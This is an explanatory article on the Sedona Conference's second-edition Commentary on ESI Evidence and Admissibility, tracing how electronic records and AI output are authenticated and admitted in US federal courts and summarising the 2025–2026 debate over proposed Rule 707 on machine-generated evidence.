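# The Sedona Conference Commentary on ESI Evidence and Admissibility, and AI-generated evidence

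## What is the Commentary, and how does electronic material become evidence?

The Sedona Conference Commentary on ESI Evidence & Admissibility is a guide for American lawyers and judges on getting electronic material into evidence in court. ESI stands for electronically stored information, such as emails, messages, photographs, databases and logs. The first edition came out in March 2008. The second, The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on ESI Evidence & Admissibility, Second Edition* (2021), is dated October 2020 and appeared in the institute's journal the following year. This edition, "the Commentary" from here on, deals mainly with the Federal Rules of Evidence, which determine what a judge or jury in a federal court may consider. Its last chapter is on artificial intelligence. Federal rulemakers have since drafted two rules on that subject, one for AI output that a party offers without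 an expert witness and one for deepfakes.

Getting material into evidence is a separate task from finding it. During discovery, the stage before trial, each side gives the other relevant documents. The Sedona Conference points out that most of the electronically stored information (ESI) that parties collect and exchange this way never goes before a court. The Commentary is about the small portion that does.

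### Who writes it, and what weight it has

The Sedona Conference is a nonprofit research and educational institute in Phoenix, Arizona, that works on antitrust, complex litigation, intellectual property, and data security and privacy law. Its publications come from working groups, and Working Group 1, which covers electronic document retention and production, wrote both editions of the Commentary.

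The Sedona Conference's *Frequently Asked Questions* outlines the procedure. The institute invites a core of members who hold differing views, and after that anyone may join. A drafting team works toward consensus, the public and outside reviewers comment, and the team revises. The group issues principles where it agrees, and guidelines or best practices where it cannot. The Sedona Conference's *Guidelines for Drafting Team Leaders* (2020) also requires leaders to keep each new text consistent with earlier Sedona publications, which probably makes sharp changes of position rare.

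Working Group 1 discussed a second edition at meetings in 2018 and 2019, circulated drafts among its members in 2019 and early 2020, and released a public draft in July 2020. The Sedona Conference took comments until September 20, and the final version followed in October.

The Commentary has no legal force, though judges may follow it if they find it persuasive. It presents the consensus views of Working Group 1, which are not necessarily the official position of the Sedona Conference. *Corporate Litigation*, an article for practitioners on JD Supra, reports that courts and litigants across the country routinely cite Sedona papers as authority. But the article is about discovery disputes and says little about how often judges rely on Sedona papers when ruling on admissibility.

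Paul W. Grimm, the project's judicial adviser, is the federal judge who wrote *Lorraine v. Markel American Insurance Co.* (2007), the decision on which both editions rely most. The long passage on certificates comes from a 2018 article by Grimm and Kevin Brady, one of the Commentary's editors-in-chief. Both men are well placed to explain *Lorraine*, but because Grimm helped produce the Commentary, its agreement with the decision is not independent support.

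### The five hurdles

In *Lorraine*, both sides wanted the court to rely on documents that nobody had sworn to or authenticated, and Grimm refused to consider any of them. The case had reached summary judgment, where a judge may decide a dispute without a trial, but only on evidence that would be admissible at trial. Grimm also set out everything a party must show before a court admits electronic material. By the Commentary's second edition, the Sedona Conference had counted nearly 1,600 citations of the decision.

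Grimm described the rules as a row of hurdles. The proponent, the party offering the item, must clear all of them, and the opponent may object at each.

1. Relevance (Rule 401): does the item make some fact that matters to the case more or less probable?
2. Authenticity (Rule 901(a)): can the proponent show that the item is what the proponent says it is?
3. Hearsay (Rules 801 to 807): if the proponent offers the item to prove that its contents are true, does the ban on out-of-court statements apply, and if so, is there an exception?
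4. Original writing (Rules 1001 to 1008): is the item an original or a duplicate, or else an acceptable substitute for one?
5. Unfair prejudice (Rule 403): does the danger of unfair prejudice, or of a similar harm such as confusing the jury, substantially outweigh the item's value as proof?

Suppose a manager at a parts supplier emails a colleague that a batch of brake pads failed inspection. In a lawsuit over a crash, the email is obviously relevant. The injured driver needs some evidence that the manager wrote it. The hearsay rule would probably not exclude it, because an employee's statement about the job is not hearsay when the opposing party offers it against the employer. A printout counts as an original if it accurately reflects the stored message. Finally, the supplier might argue under Rule 403 that an angry aside in the email would inflame the jury.

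Electronic material can meet one requirement for admission and still fail another. In *United States v. Cone* (2013), a case about counterfeit goods, a federal appeals court held that the trial judge should not have admitted certain emails under the hearsay exception for business records. A company's habit of sending and keeping emails does not make every email a business record.

The Sedona Conference warns that a party in a civil case has 14 days to object to the exhibits on the other side's pretrial list, and waives the objection if it misses the deadline. Lawyers therefore need to think about admissibility while they are still collecting documents.

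### Who decides, and how sure they must be

Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides most questions of admissibility, such as whether a hearsay exception applies. The judge must find that the necessary facts are more likely than not true. The rule's text does not state this preponderance standard; the Supreme Court adopted it in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987). The judge may consider material that the jury could not see, because the only evidence rules that bind the court at this stage are those on privilege.

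Authenticity has a lower standard, called the sufficiency standard. Under Rule 901(a), the proponent only has to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine. If the judge decides that the proponent has done so, the jury decides whether the item is genuine. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40 percent chance that an email is genuine, but accepts that a reasonable juror could find that it is. The email would be admitted under the sufficiency standard but excluded under the preponderance standard. The Sedona Conference calls the sufficiency standard "not a particularly high barrier," and cites *United States v. Safavian* (2006), where the court held that it need not find an email genuine so long as the jury might.

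The usual justification rests on Rule 104(b) and an idea called conditional relevance. *My Old Friend, "Conditional Relevance," May Not Be Dead* (Berman, 2026) quotes an example from the official note of 1972, in which a letter offered as Y's admission proves nothing unless Y wrote or authorized it. Whether Y did so is an ordinary question of fact, the kind juries routinely answer. Judges still reason this way. In a ruling covered in Sidley's *E-Discovery Update* (2023), Judge Hollander, following *Lorraine*, described a two-step process in which the judge screens the foundation and the jury then decides whether the item is genuine.

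How much the proponent must prove depends on what they say the item is. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), prosecutors offered photographs from Facebook and Instagram pages to show that the defendant had the same distinctive tattoos and similar Detroit Tigers gear to a robber. They did not need to prove who had created the pages, because the pictures mattered only for what they showed. In *United States v. Recio* (2018), prosecutors wanted the jury to treat a Facebook post as the defendant's own words. They tied him to the account through its name, an email address and more than 100 photographs of him, along with a certificate from a Facebook records custodian.

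Expert testimony must meet the stricter preponderance standard. Under Rule 702, an expert may testify only if the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. According to Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, rulemakers wrote the preponderance standard into Rule 702 in 2023 partly because many courts had treated these requirements as points for the jury to weigh. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs that committee (the Evidence Committee), which drafts changes to the rules.

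A method is reliable, in this sense, if it can be trusted to give correct results in a case like the one at hand. A printout from a breath-testing machine may be authentic, meaning it is the reading the police say it is, and still be unreliable because the machine was badly calibrated.

The text of Rule 104 may soon change. In May 2026 the Evidence Committee voted unanimously to seek public comment on amendments to both parts of the rule, and the Standing Committee above it agreed. The proposal appeared on August 14 in the Judicial Conference of the United States' *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026). Comments are due by February 15, 2027, and the amendments could take effect on December 1, 2028, at the earliest.

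The proposal would add a sentence to Rule 104(a) making the preponderance standard the default. It would also remove conditional relevance from Rule 104(b) and apply one test to every question of relevance, which is whether the jury could reasonably find that the item meets Rule 401. Drawing on a 1992 article by Ronald Allen, Furman argues that all relevance depends on some further fact. A special category for "conditional" relevance, in his view, therefore only confuses people. He adds that some courts have mistaken Rule 104(a) requirements for "conditions" and applied the easier Rule 104(b) test to them.

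This would remove the middle step in *Lorraine*'s reasoning, that authenticity gets the sufficiency standard because it is a question of conditional relevance. The standard should still apply to authenticity, because Rule 901(a) contains its own wording to that effect, the new default in Rule 104(a) would not apply where another rule provides otherwise, and the Judicial Conference of the United States lists Rule 901 among the rules that call for a lower standard. The Commentary's advice on authenticity would remain sound, but its explanation would be out of date, at least in federal court. A federal amendment would not change Maryland's version of Rule 104(b), which, as Berman notes, resembles the current federal text.

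### From the first edition to the second

The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on ESI Evidence & Admissibility* (2008) was a guide of about twenty pages. It covered a few types of data, including email, websites, chat rooms and databases. The *Commentary* noted that only a few federal cases offered guidance, and cited three: *Lorraine*, *Safavian* and *In re Vinhnee* (2005).

*Vinhnee*, from an appellate panel for bankruptcy cases in the Ninth Circuit (the western states), was by far the most demanding of them. The panel worried more about what might have happened to an electronic business record after it was stored and before trial than about how it was created. It wanted to know who had access to the database, how the system logged changes, and what backups and audits there were. It adopted, with some modification, an eleven-step foundation from the evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried.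 The proponent has to show, among other things, that the business uses a computer and that the computer is reliable, that the procedure for entering data has safeguards against error, that the business keeps the machine in good repair, and that the witness used proper procedures to obtain the readout and recognizes the exhibit as that readout. This is a much stricter test than whether a reasonable jury could believe that an email is genuine.

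The second edition dropped the test. In a footnote, the Sedona Conference explains that courts outside the Ninth Circuit have rarely cited *Vinhnee*, that few reported decisions discuss its analysis, and that judges have generally grown more comfortable with authenticating ESI. It also warns cautious practitioners that an opponent can still cite *Vinhnee* for a stricter standard, including proof of access control and an audit trail. The Conference does not argue in the footnote that the test's eleven questions were bad, and a lawyer whose records come from a complicated or poorly understood system would do well to have the answers ready.

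The book otherwise grew, to more than 130 pages. The second edition separately covers text messages, social media, fitness trackers and other connected devices, disappearing messages, digital photographs, workplace chat tools, cloud computing and emoji, and it also discusses blockchain and encryption. The growth reflects twelve years of new technology and new law, especially two 2017 rules that let a signed certificate replace a witness.

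### Certificates in place of witnesses

Before 2017, a party often had to bring a witness to court just to testify that a file was a true copy, and the opponent then conceded the point or asked no questions. Rules 902(13) and 902(14) were meant to end this waste by letting a qualified person sign a statement instead. The item is then self-authenticating unless the opponent challenges it.

Rule 902(14) covers copied data. Suppose a company wants to offer a sales spreadsheet from its accounting department's shared drive as evidence. A technician first runs a hashing program on the file in its original location. The program calculates a short string of characters, called a hash value, from the contents of a file of any size. The same contents always give the same value, and changing a single cell in the spreadsheet will almost certainly give a different one. The Sedona Conference puts the chance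 that two different data sets share a value at less than one in a billion for the common algorithms, MD5 and SHA. The technician then copies the file and hashes the copy. If the two values match, the copy is, for practical purposes, certain to be exact.

The technician then prepares a certificate that states their training and role in the case, identifies the file, records the date, time, tools and software versions, and lists both hash values. If the work calls for technical knowledge, the Sedona Conference advises choosing someone who would qualify as an expert under Rule 702, because an expert, unlike an ordinary witness, may rely on reliable information from others. If it takes several people to explain the process, each needs to sign an affidavit.

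The company then gives the opponent written notice before trial and makes the file and the certificate available for inspection. If the opponent does not object, the company has established authenticity and needs no witness to prove it. If the opponent objects, the burden of proof remains with the company, which must call the technician, or someone else with the right knowledge, to prove authenticity in the usual way.

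A matching hash proves only that two files are the same. If the original spreadsheet contains a false figure, so does the copy, and a copy of a recording that someone fabricated before the technician arrived will also match its original. The certificate also doesn't satisfy the other requirements for admissibility. If the company wants the jury to believe the sales figures, it must still deal with hearsay, most likely by showing that the spreadsheet is a business record.

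The procedure requires someone to hash the original when collecting it, but many litigants, including large organizations, just drag files onto a storage device. A lawyer who first thinks about hash values just before trial may be too late to use Rule 902(14), though a witness who sent or received the file can still authenticate it. A thorough certificate can also reveal how a party searches for and preserves its documents, which opponents normally have no right to learn. In criminal cases, the procedure also raises a constitutional question, because defendants have a right to confront the witnesses against them. The Sedona Conference suggests that courts may distinguish records made for a prosecution from records that already existed.

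Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process or system generates. There may be no original to compare them with, so the certificate has to explain why the system produces accurate results. For a set of monthly sales reports, the signer would describe the system, how it gathers, processes and stores the data, and how it produced those reports. The Commentary's other example is the location data that a smartphone embeds in a photograph, which a prosecutor might use to place a defendant at the scene. In *La Force v. Gosmith* (2017), a judge found an attorney's declaration about printouts of web pages insufficient under the rule. Even a sufficient certificate establishes only authenticity. Furman cites the official note to Rule 902(13), under which the opponent can still object that the information is unreliable.

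The Commentary appears to swap Rules 902(13) and 902(14) by mistake in its email section. Pages 99 and 100 put machine-generated information, such as system metadata, under Rule 902(13), and data copied from a device, such as an email or a spreadsheet, under Rule 902(14). Page 106, in the email section, puts an email under Rule 902(13) as copied data and system metadata under Rule 902(14) as a system-generated record. The text of the rules agrees with pages 99 and 100, so a lawyer who drafted a certificate from page 106 alone would invoke the wrong rule.

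## How does the Commentary say AI output should be admitted?

Part V, the last chapter of the Commentary (pages 183 to 191), applies the rules on authenticity to the output of AI systems. It covers acknowledged AI evidence, which the proponent openly presents as the product of AI, such as a facial recognition match or a forecast that a defendant will reoffend. In 2020 the Sedona Conference could find no reported decision that dealt thoroughly with the admissibility of such evidence. With little case law to report, the Commentary mostly argues here for a way of interpreting rules that predate the technology.

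Much of the argument is Paul Grimm's. In a footnote, the editors thank him for letting them "borrow extensively" from a forthcoming law review article, and add that the final text is a consensus. The article, *Artificial Intelligence as Evidence*, by Grimm, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, came out in December 2021. They describe the Commentary's AI pages as a preview of their own work. Grossman and Cormack are computer scientists at the University of Waterloo in Canada, and Grossman is also a lawyer. Because the two texts share a source, a lawyer who cites both is not citing two independent opinions. The article is far longer than the Commentary's AI chapter and often supplies reasoning that the chapter leaves out.

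### From relevance to authentication

No federal rule of evidence deals specifically with AI, and the Sedona Conference does not ask for one. Under Rule 102, courts should apply the rules in a way that is fair, avoids needless expense and develops the law of evidence. The chapter therefore treats the existing rules as flexible enough to cover AI. Grimm and colleagues agree, while noting that amendments come slowly and the technology changes fast.

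The first requirement is relevance. The Sedona Conference reasons that if the proponent cannot show that a system produces accurate results, the system's output is unreliable and irrelevant, and a court may never admit irrelevant evidence. An article from the State Bar of Wisconsin repeats this almost word for word.

The claim is too strong. Rule 401 requires only slight value as proof. A program that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60 percent of the time is not much use, but it does better than chance, and an untested program may turn out to be excellent. Grimm and colleagues are more careful. They concede that under Rule 401 alone, AI output of unproven quality arguably has some tendency to prove a point. They also rely on Rule 403, because a judge cannot tell whether AI output will mislead a jury without knowing how well the system works. This is a better argument, although Rule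 403 favors admission.

Lawyers and judges need to understand an AI system to assess its accuracy. The chapter's example is BlueDot, a Canadian company whose AI identified an emerging health risk in Wuhan, China, in late 2019 and then predicted how Covid-19 would spread. Engineers, ecologists, geographers and veterinarians spent a year developing the algorithm, using thousands of examples to train it to detect 150 deadly pathogens. The Sedona Conference asks the reader to imagine proving in court that such a system is reliable. Technically trained people may be able to explain what the algorithm did but still struggle to explain how its creators programmed it or why its results are accurate. One famous success would not be enough, and a court would also want to know how often BlueDot had raised false alarms. The Commentary gives no figures on this.

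The Sedona Conference classes proof of accuracy as "fundamentally" an issue of authentication, because the proponent has to show that the technology produces the results they claim for it. The rest of the chapter depends on this classification. The proponent of an email usually claims only that it is the message the manager sent, but the chapter makes accuracy part of the claim for AI output. On this approach, even a printout from a badly calibrated breath-test machine would fail authentication.

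Grimm and colleagues explain why hearsay and the original writing rule matter less for AI output. The hearsay rule applies to statements that people make. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map marker and coordinates that Google Earth generated automatically were not hearsay, because no person had stated anything. The original writing rule seldom causes trouble because a party will normally want the jury to see the output itself.

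### Three ways to prove accuracy

Rule 901(b) lists ten examples of how to authenticate an item. The Sedona Conference selects two of them for AI output, along with the certificate under Rule 902(13).

Rule 901(b)(1) allows a witness with either personal knowledge of the facts or expert qualifications to testify that the item is what the proponent says it is. Relying on personal knowledge works poorly for a system like BlueDot's, because the proponent might have to call many specialists, each able to testify only about their own part. A single expert who can draw on what the specialists report may be enough.

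Rule 901(b)(9) allows the proponent to describe a process or system and show that it produces an accurate result. The witnesses will usually be the same people who would testify under Rule 901(b)(1), but that rule does not mention accuracy, which Rule 901(b)(9) requires.

A certificate under Rule 902(13) puts the same proof in writing. The Sedona Conference warns that it must be as detailed as live testimony, and that the signers must be as well qualified as the witnesses they replace. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay the *Texas Law Review* published online in 2026, covers two recent cases that support this warning. In *Magee v. Noe* (2023), a judge held that data on a UPS truck's movements was not self-authenticating, because the certificates did not address the accuracy of the system that recorded it. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), prosecutors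 offered spreadsheets of encrypted messages, which someone had allegedly decrypted and organized using AI. The judge refused to issue a blanket ruling before trial admitting them, because the certificate did nothing to establish where the information came from or whether it was reliable.

### Why the chapter recommends more proof than the rule requires

The Sedona Conference describes the sufficiency standard as 51 percent, slightly better than a coin toss, and predicts that judges will be reluctant to let a jury consider something as complex as AI output under such a low standard. This overstates the test, because the judge need not be even 51 percent sure.

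The chapter therefore advises proponents to offer as much proof as they can, and to organize it around the five factors that the Supreme Court set out for scientific testimony in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Applied to an AI system, they raise these questions:

1. Testing: has anyone checked the system's results against known answers?
2. Peer review and publication: has the developer published the method, so that other specialists could look for faults in it?
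3. Error rate: how often is the system wrong? The chapter says the rate must not be "unacceptably high" but gives no figure.
4. Standards and controls: did the developer follow standard procedures in building the system, and did the operator follow them in using it?
5. General acceptance: do specialists in the field accept the method?

Grossman gave a more pointed version when she and Grimm appeared before the Evidence Committee. Losey (2024), in *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence*, quotes her questions for a judge to ask: how the developers trained the algorithm, what they tested it on, who did the testing, and whether the testers were independent.

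A developer may refuse to answer by claiming that the details are trade secrets. The Sedona Conference counts this secrecy against the proponent, who will find it harder to show that the method works. Grimm and colleagues go further and would have the judge offer the proponent a choice between disclosing the information under a protective order and proving the system's accuracy and consistency some other way. They would exclude the evidence if the proponent can do neither. When the proponent is a government body, secrecy can also violate the right to a fair procedure. When Houston teachers sued over an AI-based system used to evaluate them, the court let their constitutional claim proceed largely because they could not see the algorithms and data needed to check their scores.

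### A face match from a dark photograph

In a hypothetical burglary trial, prosecutors want to use the output of a face-matching program. The program matched the defendant's driver's license photo to a dark still from a shop's security camera, the only picture of the burglar. In the developer's tests, the program had an error rate of 3 percent on 1,000 clear photographs.

Under Rule 901(b)(1), the prosecutors might call the detective who ran the search to testify that she uploaded the still and that the program returned the defendant's name. That proves the exhibit is what the program produced, but she probably doesn't know whether the program was right. In *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence*, Grossman and Grimm (2025) say of real facial recognition tools that an officer may know how to use one without being able to explain how its makers developed,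 trained and tested it. The prosecutors need an expert, who could rely on the developer's test records if others in the field would.

Under Rule 901(b)(9), the expert has to describe how the program compares faces and show that it produces accurate results. The 3 percent error rate came from a test on clear photographs, so it does not establish how accurate the program is on dark stills from a camera above a shop door. Poor light hides details that the program may depend on, and the camera records faces at an angle. The expert needs a test on dark stills from similar cameras. If the developer ran one and found 50 errors in 200 images, the error rate would be 25 percent, more than eight times the original figure.

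The kind of error matters too. The defense has a much stronger argument if all 30 errors in the first test were false matches than if all 30 were missed matches, in which case the program never identified the wrong person.

The certificate under Rule 902(13) would need to cover all of this. A certificate that gave the 3 percent rate but left out the lighting would be incomplete, and if the defense objected, the prosecutors would need a live witness after all. General acceptance would not solve the problem either, because specialists might trust a method for passport photographs but not for dark stills.

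### Does reliability belong under authentication?

Suppose the judge in this case thinks the program probably does not work in the dark, but accepts that a reasonable jury could disagree. If reliability is part of authentication, the match meets that requirement under the sufficiency standard. If Rule 702 governs, the judge would exclude it under the preponderance standard.

The chapter's main weakness is that it leaves reliability under the easier standard and then advises proponents to aim higher. That advice is prudent, but it gives a judge no clear power to require more. The Commentary is also inconsistent about whether the judge or the jury decides. Page 95 places authenticity under Rule 104(b), which leaves the final decision to the jury, but the discussion of AI on page 189 calls the judge the gatekeeper and cites Rule 104(a).

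There are good reasons for the judge to decide. Jurors who conclude that a letter is forged can disregard it fairly easily, but they may find it harder to disregard a computer's match after two days of expert testimony about it.

The gap is narrower in practice, because an expert who testifies under Rule 901 must still satisfy Rule 702. The lower standard matters most when no expert appears, the situation draft Rule 707 addresses. Courts sometimes do without an expert. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a stolen mail case, a federal appeals court accepted tracking data from an Apple AirTag through a witness who did not know how the device worked internally. But the judge in *Loma Deli Grocery Corp. v. United States* (2021) suggested that an algorithm's output would need an expert report, though the underlying data would not.

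Grossman and Grimm would keep Rule 901(b)(9) but replace "accurate" with "valid and reliable." They think "accurate" is too weak, since a broken watch is accurate twice a day. A valid system measures what it is supposed to measure, and a reliable one, in this narrower scientific sense, does so consistently. For acknowledged AI evidence, the proponent would also have to describe the training data and software and show that they produced valid and reliable results "in this instance." Under that requirement, the prosecutors with the dark photograph could no longer rely on a test of clear ones.

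But the new text would still be one example in a list, so proponents could choose another method, which Grossman and Grimm consider an advantage. A party could avoid the stricter wording by using Rule 901(b)(1), and the sufficiency standard would still apply. Losey recounts that the Evidence Committee declined the proposal in April 2024. The committee considered a revised version that November and decided to develop its own rule.

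Edward Imwinkelried, who devised the eleven-step test in *Vinhnee*, would abolish Rule 901(b)(9). He argues that every other example in Rule 901(b) is a way to authenticate a particular document, recording or image, whereas this one is a way to validate a system that produces such items, which makes it "an apple among oranges." He would have courts assess AI tools under the standards for reliability.

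Daniel Capra, a law professor and the Evidence Committee's Reporter, replied in an October 2025 memo. He conceded that the rule confuses authenticity with reliability, but warned that abolishing it could disrupt the proof of simple machine records, such as readings from electric scales and blood pressure machines. The Committee agreed in November that the rule was an odd fit, but did not change it.

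*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* tests Capra's warning against the case law. A search of two legal databases found only 19 federal opinions on the rule issued between January 1, 2020 and April 1, 2026, 12 of them civil and seven criminal. Courts found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible in 12 of the 19 and excluded it in seven. Proponents had used Rule 901(b)(9) in just two. In the other 17, the court or the opponent raised the rule, and the evidence was still admissible or potentially admissible in ten. Thirteen of the 19 opinions also mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge, the obvious substitute for the rule.

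Almost all the evidence came from phones, computers and similar devices, and none came from a scale or a blood pressure machine. This weakens Capra's warning but doesn't refute it because, as the essay acknowledges, courts don't write opinions about undisputed scale readings. The sample also provides little evidence about AI, which was involved in only one case, *Gogic*. It does show that courts applying the rule treat accuracy as part of authenticity, so both the text and the practice support the Commentary's reading. The essay concludes that the rule should perhaps stay for now, as a check on digital evidence that involves no AI and is introduced through an ordinary witness.

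Abolition would not fix the problem for AI, because a proponent could instead use Rule 901(b)(1), which does not require accuracy. A stricter standard would have to come from outside the authentication rules.

### What Sedona has done since

The chapter ends with a promise that Working Group 1 will follow the subject and update the Commentary as appropriate, but a third edition does not appear to have come out. Much of The Sedona Conference's work on AI now takes place in the newer Working Group 13, which covers AI and the law. The *Working Group 13 Midyear Meeting 2025 Agenda* lists teams working on shared definitions, a guide to AI governance, a comparison of regulations and a custom AI tool. One session touched on evidence, along with copyright. The group was still brainstorming publications when it met that September, according to The National Law Review's *The Sedona Conference Working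 Group 13 Contemplates Potential Legal Reform* (2025).

Thomas Allman, chair emeritus of Working Group 1, has moved away from the chapter's confidence in the existing rules. He submitted testimony to the rulemakers in January 2026, and in *Summary of Allman Testimony regarding Proposed FRE 707* (2026) he argues that unreliable "black-box" evidence needs its own rule, with a presumption against admitting it.

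## Should AI output offered without an expert have to meet the test for expert testimony?

Courts already check whether AI output is reliable when an expert witness uses it. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over the management of a trust, an expert had used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to check his calculation of damages. He could not remember what he had typed, say what sources Copilot had drawn on, or explain how it worked. The court entered one prompt into Copilot repeatedly, got a different figure each time, and found the expert's calculation untrustworthy. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), by contrast, a federal judge let an expert testify even though he had checked his finished conclusions with ChatGPT, because they rested on his own analysis and decades of engineering experience. Both cases appear in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' agenda book for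 its May meeting (2026).

The same output may avoid this check if no expert presents it. A party can offer it with a certificate under Rule 902(13), or through a witness who, as Furman puts it, "pressed the button." Rule 702 does not clearly apply, because it governs expert testimony, and the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply either. The party would then only have to authenticate the output, under the easier sufficiency standard. A party who cannot find an expert to vouch for a program could therefore have a better chance of getting its output admitted by not using one.

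Capra, the Evidence Committee's Reporter, cites *Gafford*, the stolen mail case, as an example. The witness tested her AirTag by mailing it to her brother, then mailed it to herself and tracked it to the defendant's home. Capra thinks this foundation was adequate only because the standard under Rule 901(b)(9) is so low. But an AirTag mostly reports its location, and Capra says devices that simply record data are not the problem.

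A face match is a better example, because a person would normally need expertise to give the same opinion. In *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025), a man sued the St. Louis police after they jailed him largely because of a mistaken match. The judge allowed his claim that the department had failed to train its officers, but did not decide whether a jury could have seen the match.

### The draft published in August 2025

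The Evidence Committee wrote a separate Rule 707 rather than amend Rule 702, which covers all expert testimony and had changed as recently as 2023. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, the draft went out for public comment on August 15, 2025.

Its first sentence covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence coming from a witness. A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The second sentence exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments." The official note's examples were a mercury thermometer, a battery-operated digital thermometer and an electronic scale.

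Draft Rule 707 would make much of the Commentary's advice mandatory. The Commentary recommends that proponents organize their proof around the *Daubert* factors, but they can meet the sufficiency standard without doing so. Under the draft rule, they would have to persuade the judge, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the system's method was reliable and that the system had applied it reliably in this case. A certificate under Rule 902(13) could still authenticate the output but would not be enough to get it admitted.

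The official note would also settle which rule governs reliability. Output that satisfied Rule 707 would automatically satisfy Rule 901(b)(9), but not the other way around. In the burglary example, the detective could no longer get the face match before the jury just by describing how she ran the search.

Grimm and Grossman (2026), who both worked on the Commentary's AI chapter, welcomed proposed Rule 707. They told the rulemakers that Rule 702 and the *Daubert* cases already supply the tools for judging AI evidence. They also said that parties often call the wrong person to lay a technical foundation, and that Rule 707 would stop them from using an unqualified witness to avoid Rule 702. They did not expect a *Daubert* hearing in every case, because judges could order early disclosure and decide challenges before trial.

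### Too broad, or too permissive?

The Evidence Committee held two public hearings in January 2026 and received more than 70 written comments. Capra counted 59 that addressed Rule 707. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Some opponents feared that the rule would exclude ordinary evidence, and others feared that it would let in AI evidence that no expert had examined.

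Most critics disliked the term "machine-generated." The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, objected in *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026) that the term covered everything from household appliances to mobile phones. The Washington Legal Foundation said the term did not focus specifically enough on AI.

Capra replied that the term hardly mattered, because the rule covered only output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. He argued that the draft could have said just "evidence" with the same effect. He was right about the rule's first sentence, but the second made the rule easy to misread by exempting output such as thermometer readings. As the Justice Department pointed out, those readings are not expert testimony, so exempting them made sense only if the rule reached further than Capra said. Capra conceded that the exemption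 was probably unnecessary.

Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of corporations and defense lawyers, agreed that the problem was real but thought the draft rule was too permissive. The official note warned that proponents would find it hard to meet the standard without an expert, but the rule did not require one. LCJ wanted an expert to be required by default. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wanted one required every time, partly because the documents a proponent might offer instead often come from the company selling the tool.

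Capra said that people often mistakenly think the rule would make AI evidence easier to admit. Courts can already admit such evidence without an expert, and the rule would add a requirement. He compared Rule 707 to a road sign reading "Go Back" and hoped that parties would respond by calling experts, so that nobody would ever use it.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, among others, argued that a test designed for human experts does not suit AI. The Innocence Project proposed a separate list of questions, including whether the training data represented the relevant population and whether the system had proved accurate at this kind of task. Capra answered that each question already fits under Rule 702. On accuracy at the task, he cited *Washington v. Puloka*, in which a Washington court excluded AI evidence because the tool was not made for the purpose. The strongest reason for borrowing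 Rule 702's test is his warning that separate standards could make the same program admissible or inadmissible depending on whether an expert testified.

Jonathan, Benjamin and Timothy Redgrave proposed barring AI output as expert testimony but admitting it as "ordinary fact evidence" where appropriate. Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth, who first suggested Rule 707, replied that this exception would leave the bar with little effect.

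### Do the existing rules already do the job?

The Justice Department argued that Rule 707 would be redundant because Rule 702 already applies to output that needs an expert, and neither rule would apply to output that doesn't. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association also called the rule redundant, although Capra's summary of the comments lists no submission from the association.

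The Department's argument assumes that judges will insist on an expert whenever the output calls for one. Nothing in Rule 702 clearly tells them to do so when a party offers the output with only a certificate. Capra also rejected the other rules that critics cited:

- **Rule 901(b)(9)** mentions accuracy, but only the sufficiency standard applies.
- **Rule 403** does not let a judge exclude evidence for being unreliable. The judge has to weigh its value on the assumption that the jury will believe it. In *United States v. Evans* (2013), an appeals court found that a trial judge had made a legal error by excluding a birth certificate he did not trust.
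- **Rule 611(a)** lets judges control how parties present evidence. Capra once collected 25 kinds of action that courts had taken under it, and none involved excluding unreliable evidence.

His point about Rule 403 is a problem for Grimm and his co-authors, who had relied on that rule to keep out AI output of unproven quality.

Judges can still reach strict results without a new rule, as in *Gogic*, where a bare certificate was not enough. Capra accepted that the ruling might have served Rule 707's purpose, but he thought relying on the authentication rules was risky. He also suggested that the judge may have been wrong to treat a reliability question as an authenticity question.

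Members of the Sedona Conference were divided. Writing as a member of Working Group 13, Polenberg (2026) objected in *Public Comment on Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* that the rule would turn reliability, which usually affects how much weight evidence deserves, into a barrier to admission. Capra replied that Rule 702 does the same to human experts. Thomas Allman testified in January in favor of a special rule for black-box evidence, but said in a later comment that Rule 707 was premature. He suggested amending Rule 901(b)(9) to require a specific account of how the AI reached its conclusion, but that would leave the sufficiency standard in place.

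### Is it happening yet?

The Justice Department called the problem "largely hypothetical" and said there were only a handful of anecdotal cases. According to written testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), a party was unlikely to offer AI output through a non-expert or a certificate. The Federal Magistrate Judges Association also preferred to wait and see what problems arose.

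Criminal defense lawyers and civil liberties groups disagreed. The ACLU said prosecutors often introduce the results of investigative tools through police officers who know only how to operate them. The New York City Bar Association also thought the time was right for such a rule, because juries might accept this evidence uncritically. Nicole Owens, who heads the federal defenders' office in Idaho, testified that police and prosecutors already use AI to match patterns, classify data and enhance recordings. She said few cases are reported because trial judges often rule on these questions without a written opinion.

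Her explanation is plausible, but it would also make the size of the problem hard to check, and she gave no figures. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since prosecutors would have to find more experts and defendants would gain a new ground for objecting. Of the commenters who addressed timing, 24 wanted a rule now and 12 thought it premature. Those are counts of opinions, so they don't measure how often courts see such evidence.

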